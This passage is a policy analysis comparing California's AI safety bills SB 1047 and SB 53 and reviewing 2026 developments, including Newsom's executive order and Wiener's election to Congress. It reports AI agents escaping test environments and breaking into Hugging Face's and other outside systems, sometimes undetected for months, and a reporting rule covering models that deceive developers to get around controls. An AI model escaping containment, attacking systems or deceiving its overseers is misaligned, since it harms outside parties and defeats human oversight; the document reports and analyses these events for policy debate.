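The definition of a critical safety incident narrowed before the bill was signed. The July version would have given a developer 15 days to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a report only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

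Legislators changed the rule on loss of control in the same way. In July it covered financial and property damage, but the final version covers only death and bodily injury. A model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone would apparently not count, because the law's separate category for catastrophic harm starts at $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Legislators lowered that casualty threshold from 100 people in the July version, which made this one part of the definition broader.

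The working group's advice to start narrowly partly supports the changes. But the group worried that too many reports would hide the important ones, and thefts of frontier models' weights are unlikely to be numerous. Such thefts are also among the events a state would most want to hear about before anyone is hurt.

Developers must still report one category of incident even if no one is injured. It covers a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls this a "world-first requirement" and gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safeguards against helping with weapons are working.

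### The threshold Newsom accepted

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size, and a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies that train models above it must publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

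The law does fix two problems with the earlier threshold. It sets no minimum training cost, so a model remains covered even if computing becomes cheaper. It also applies only to general-purpose models, so the developer of the $150 million weather model in the earlier example would have no duties under it.

However, the law does not address the $2 million biology model, which was the better example for Newsom's case. It arguably leaves a larger gap than SB 1047 did, because it excludes more companies from its main duties. If a law limited to the largest models gives the public a false sense of security, this one does too. The Legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that it might then need to pass more legislation.

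Newsom could reply that the harm from a crude threshold depends on what the law requires of developers above it. A developer wrongly covered by SB 1047 would have faced audits and a legal duty of care, while one wrongly covered by SB 53 has to publish some documents. This answers the complaint that SB 1047 went too far well, but it does not address the dangerous models that neither bill covers.

The working group's advice partly supports the design. Legislators did use computation as a first filter, but the second test measures the company's revenue rather than the model's danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports a concern that developers might stay just below 10^26 operations or structure their businesses to avoid the revenue threshold. The law makes avoiding the revenue threshold harder by counting affiliates' revenue.

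SB 53 is also less adaptable than the bill Newsom vetoed, although he had written that "adaptability is critical". SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing thresholds every year, and the July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers it covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only send the Legislature recommended changes each year.

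### Success or retreat

Wiener presented SB 53 as a success. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), he thanked Newsom for convening the working group and "working with us to refine the legislation", and said the law would promote innovation while establishing guardrails. The group's three leaders, including Li, said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

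He had good reason to be pleased, since the law supplied some of the binding rules he had wanted. A large frontier developer must now follow the safety framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. This requirement also narrows the gap in whistleblower law that the working group had identified, because a large developer that breaks its own safety policy now breaks the law.

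Critics saw the bill as a retreat. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in the week after the 29 August amendments, called it "watered-down" and its enforcement more "trust" than "verify", since without audits the state would depend almost entirely on insiders to reveal violations. The law's findings repeat several of the working group's principles almost word for word, but the Legislature dropped third-party evaluations from the group's list of key instruments, which also included whistleblower protections and public information. Large developers must still explain how they use outside assessors and disclose how far these were involved.

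The San Francisco Public Press judged that legislators had weakened every provision to some degree. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the amount depends on severity. The cap is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties.

The loss of the duty of care matters most. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. Under SB 53, the developer largely sets its own standard, and a company complies if it writes an undemanding framework and follows it. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the findings, which create no obligation. Transformer pointed out that published frameworks might still help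 by showing courts in future lawsuits what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

Industry opposition to SB 53 was quieter than opposition to SB 1047 had been in 2024. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* reports that Anthropic described the law's requirements as "practical safeguards" that formalised what many companies already did. This overlap with existing practice helps explain both the industry's support and the critics' disappointment.

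OpenAI asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Transformer reported that companies were complaining, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

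The veto made SB 53 necessary, and the working group's report shaped most of what Wiener added in July. His statement on the veto had said only that he would keep trying. SB 1047 could no longer become law, so the fairest comparison for SB 53 is the strongest bill Newsom would have signed in 2025. It is unclear whether that bill could have included audits, because the participants have not explained who asked for which cuts. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press on 17 September, four days after the final vote, that he could not recall many of the details.

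## What the events of 2026 show about the dispute

### Computing power and danger

Both SB 1047 and SB 53 use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the models that most need oversight. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less computation than that to train, as Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of the models below the threshold set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

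SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Anthropic's figure also includes this later training, according to a social media clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). By the law's method, then, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models.

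Anthropic can still fall under SB 53, which applies to a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more. But some of the law's duties apply only to individual models above the threshold. A company that trained a leading model with 6 × 10^25 operations would not have to publish a report on that model or tell the state if the model escaped its control and killed someone. A less efficient competitor that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a weaker model would have to do both.

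SB 1047 would have had the same gap. The model in this example costs $60 million at the price assumed earlier, $1 million per 10^24 operations. The bill would not have covered it even if the state had lowered the computing threshold in 2027, because the $100 million condition would have stayed in place. Under SB 53, any change is up to the Legislature, which is due to receive the Department of Technology's first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

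Newsom was therefore right that a threshold based on computation could give false assurance, but less right about the reason. He had warned about small, specialised models, whereas the models now falling below the threshold are general-purpose products of one of the world's leading AI companies. They fall below it because training has become more efficient, which is closer to the objection the International Center for Law & Economics raised in 2024.

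Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. This measure can miss large differences in capability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining loss but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. SB 53 at least counts the reinforcement learning that produces such gains, though this does not show how much a model has gained.

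Anthropic would rather combine measures of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems they perform. This resembles what Newsom wanted in 2024, which was rules based on a model's actual risks. It does not solve the old problem of deciding which models to test.

One solution would be to choose companies by revenue and test all their leading models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved towards this in July 2025, when it amended SB 53 to make developers set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. The signed law still requires large frontier developers to describe such thresholds, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Dropping that condition would cover the efficient Claude models, but not the $2 million biology model if a small laboratory built it.

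### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The law's narrow definitions explain how that could happen. A break-in with no injuries and modest losses meets neither the definition for loss of control nor the one for catastrophic harm. It could still fall under the category for deception, since an agent that escapes a test might well have deceived its developer, but deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

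The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have covered the hack, because its rule on loss of control still included financial damage, and cleaning up after a break-in costs money.

SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, if the model was large enough. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if no harm occurred, as long as this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Those harms included large cyberattacks, so a model breaking into another company's systems without being asked to could well have qualified. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. But Kaplan's disclosure shows that we can no longer safely assume a leading model would exceed both of the bill's thresholds for coverage.

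Pho reports that Wiener called choosing a narrower law a mistake and said Newsom should have gone with the original draft. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law by then, and in August it asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The state could still act despite the reporting gap. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), a claim no court has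 yet tested. Still, the investigation began about two months after the hack, and under either of Wiener's broader texts the state would have had the basic facts within days or weeks.

The incident also weakens the case for the alternative Newsom hinted at in his veto message, which was to regulate AI according to where people use it. The agents were in a test environment, so a law that applied only once people used them in a place like a hospital or a power station would have taken effect too late. On this point the events favour Wiener's design, because SB 1047's first duties applied before training began.

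### "No binding restrictions"

Wiener wrote in 2024 that AI companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which was close to true at the time. President Biden's executive order on AI called for developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, but it did not limit what they could build or release.

The line is now out of date, largely because of Wiener's work. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it requires large frontier developers, among other duties, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from their use of AI models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

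But these duties restrict companies only lightly. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state regulatory control. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

President Trump has laid out a framework under which companies regulate themselves. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, which could lead to penalties but is not a safety rule. Representative Lori Trahan has published a new draft of the FRONTIER Act. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would set a national minimum for AI legislation. Wiener's complaint about paralysis in Congress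 still holds, and Newsom now makes it himself. In his September order, he blames the lack of federal action on "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders".

Outside auditing still depends on voluntary commitments. Newsom signed two laws on it in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor or a verification organization. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which check AI models and systems for safety risks, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Lost Coast Outpost reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will accept outside monitoring, but no California law would stop them from changing their minds.

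The Hugging Face hack gives Wiener's argument about such promises some support, though less than it might seem. OpenAI already had strong reasons of its own to keep its agents contained, but it failed to do so. A legal duty would have added to those reasons and might have led the company to spend more on containment. But if OpenAI failed because it lacked the technical skill, a legal duty would not have supplied it.

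### What Newsom now proposes

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026, amid public alarm over several incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents had escaped tests and attacked outside systems. Earlier that month a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

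The order placed no new duties on developers. It required the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, and the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out two days late. The table compares SB 1047 with the ideas in the order and with the recommendations as summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

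| | SB 1047 | Ideas in the September order | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Verification organizations working inside large developers' laboratories | Independent testing through training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | A "kill switch", with continuing outside checks that it works | Verified shutdown plans; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
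| Safety standards | Developers write protocols and must take reasonable care | Outside verification of developers' safety documents | The state sets minimum standards |
| Incident reports | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" | Wider reporting |
| AI that builds its own successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | State power to cap its development and use |

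Outside audits and shutdown, both part of the bill Newsom vetoed, have returned in stronger form. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit once a year, while the order raises the possibility of verification organizations placed inside the laboratory. The new proposal would let the state order a shutdown itself, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous violation.

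State safety standards go further than either of Wiener's bills, since both let developers write their own protocols. SB 1047 also had no counterpart to the cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. The Governor's summary calls this a "potentially dangerous scenario" and warns that humans could lose sight of how AI develops. That is a reasonable case for acting early, but it rests on a forecast rather than the empirical evidence Newsom previously demanded.

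The proposal moves away from the size-based threshold for coverage. The summary describes minimum standards that "all AI companies must follow", and mentions neither computing power nor revenue. Such a rule would cover the efficient Claude models and the biology model. It would also expose start-ups and university spin-offs to the costs that Newsom worried about in 2024, unless the standards were less demanding for companies whose models can do little harm. The September order took a more cautious approach, suggesting that verification organizations be placed only with large frontier developers.

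None of this is law. Newsom suggested a special session of the Legislature in September, but his term ends in January 2027, so legislators and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide on most of these ideas. Even the voluntary auditing system will take time, because the order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations.

### Whether waiting was wise

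Newsom's defenders can say that he used the two years well. The working group produced principles that many in the industry could accept, and SB 53 turned some of them into law. When the hacks happened, California already had safety frameworks to verify, an office to receive incident reports and a legal definition to widen. The order gives the same account, crediting both the group and the law. Newsom can also point out that he acted before the "major catastrophe" he had said California could not wait for.

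The fullest version of this defence is in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's review of SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026). *Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too soon may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The review calls the law a "critical first step" and says California must now strengthen its system for testing models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

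The review's contributors are well informed but not detached. They include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. One of the review's advisers now works at OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

If SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence, as they argue, its reporting rule failed an early and important test. The law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, which did more to change Newsom's policy than any report the law is known to have produced. The decision to start with transparency is less to blame than the cuts of August and September 2025, which removed the wording that would probably have covered the hack. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in order to gather evidence, he had good reason to resist those cuts, whoever asked for them.

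Wiener's case is also incomplete, because nobody has shown that SB 1047 would have prevented any of the incidents. The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models did not apply to a model that a developer was only testing. Its safety protocols had to address disasters such as cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage, and a developer could have met that standard without preventing smaller break-ins. Its shutdown requirement would have helped only after somebody noticed a problem, and Newsom's order refers to agents that hacked other companies "undetected for months".

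Audits might have done more. An auditor who examined how a company isolated its test environments could have found a weakness before an agent did. But SB 1047's audits were to begin in 2026, and a developer might not have completed its first by July. California also will not publish its criteria for certifying verification organizations until 2027, which suggests that good auditors would have been scarce. However, a legal requirement passed in 2024 would have given firms a stronger reason to train them than the voluntary system did.

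The more modest case for SB 1047 is stronger. Under the bill, the state would probably have learned about the hack sooner, if the model was covered, and the largest developers would have had their first outside audits by the end of 2026. Newsom now wants versions of both requirements. Waiting delayed them by at least two years, but it gave California a law that most of the industry could accept and a clearer idea of what the next one should contain.

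### Wiener in Congress

Wiener will not be in the state legislature to write that law. In November 2026 he won the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving, and his opponent conceded the day after the election, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

Wiener's demands are broader than they were in 2024. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), a summary of an interview with MIT Technology Review, says he wants a strong federal AI regulator, testing and auditing requirements, whistleblower protections and a kill switch. He opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws. He points to a proposal for the regulator by Ro Khanna, one of the House Democrats who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047.

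Wiener has also become more worried. Asked about AI policy after his victory, he called a new report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models, "very concerning". Many readers took the report as evidence that AI was already contributing meaningfully to its own improvement. "We need to slow this down," he said, though SB 1047 had not tried to slow AI development in general.

Wiener's campaign benefited from more than $3 million from Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. When opponents criticised this support, Wiener replied, according to Newsroom America, that he had earned it by getting AI rules passed before any other American lawmaker. The order of events supports his account, since he wrote SB 1047 before Anthropic was willing to say even that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But he will now vote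 on rules for Anthropic and its competitors, and a company can favour regulation partly because it expects to bear the cost more easily than its competitors can.
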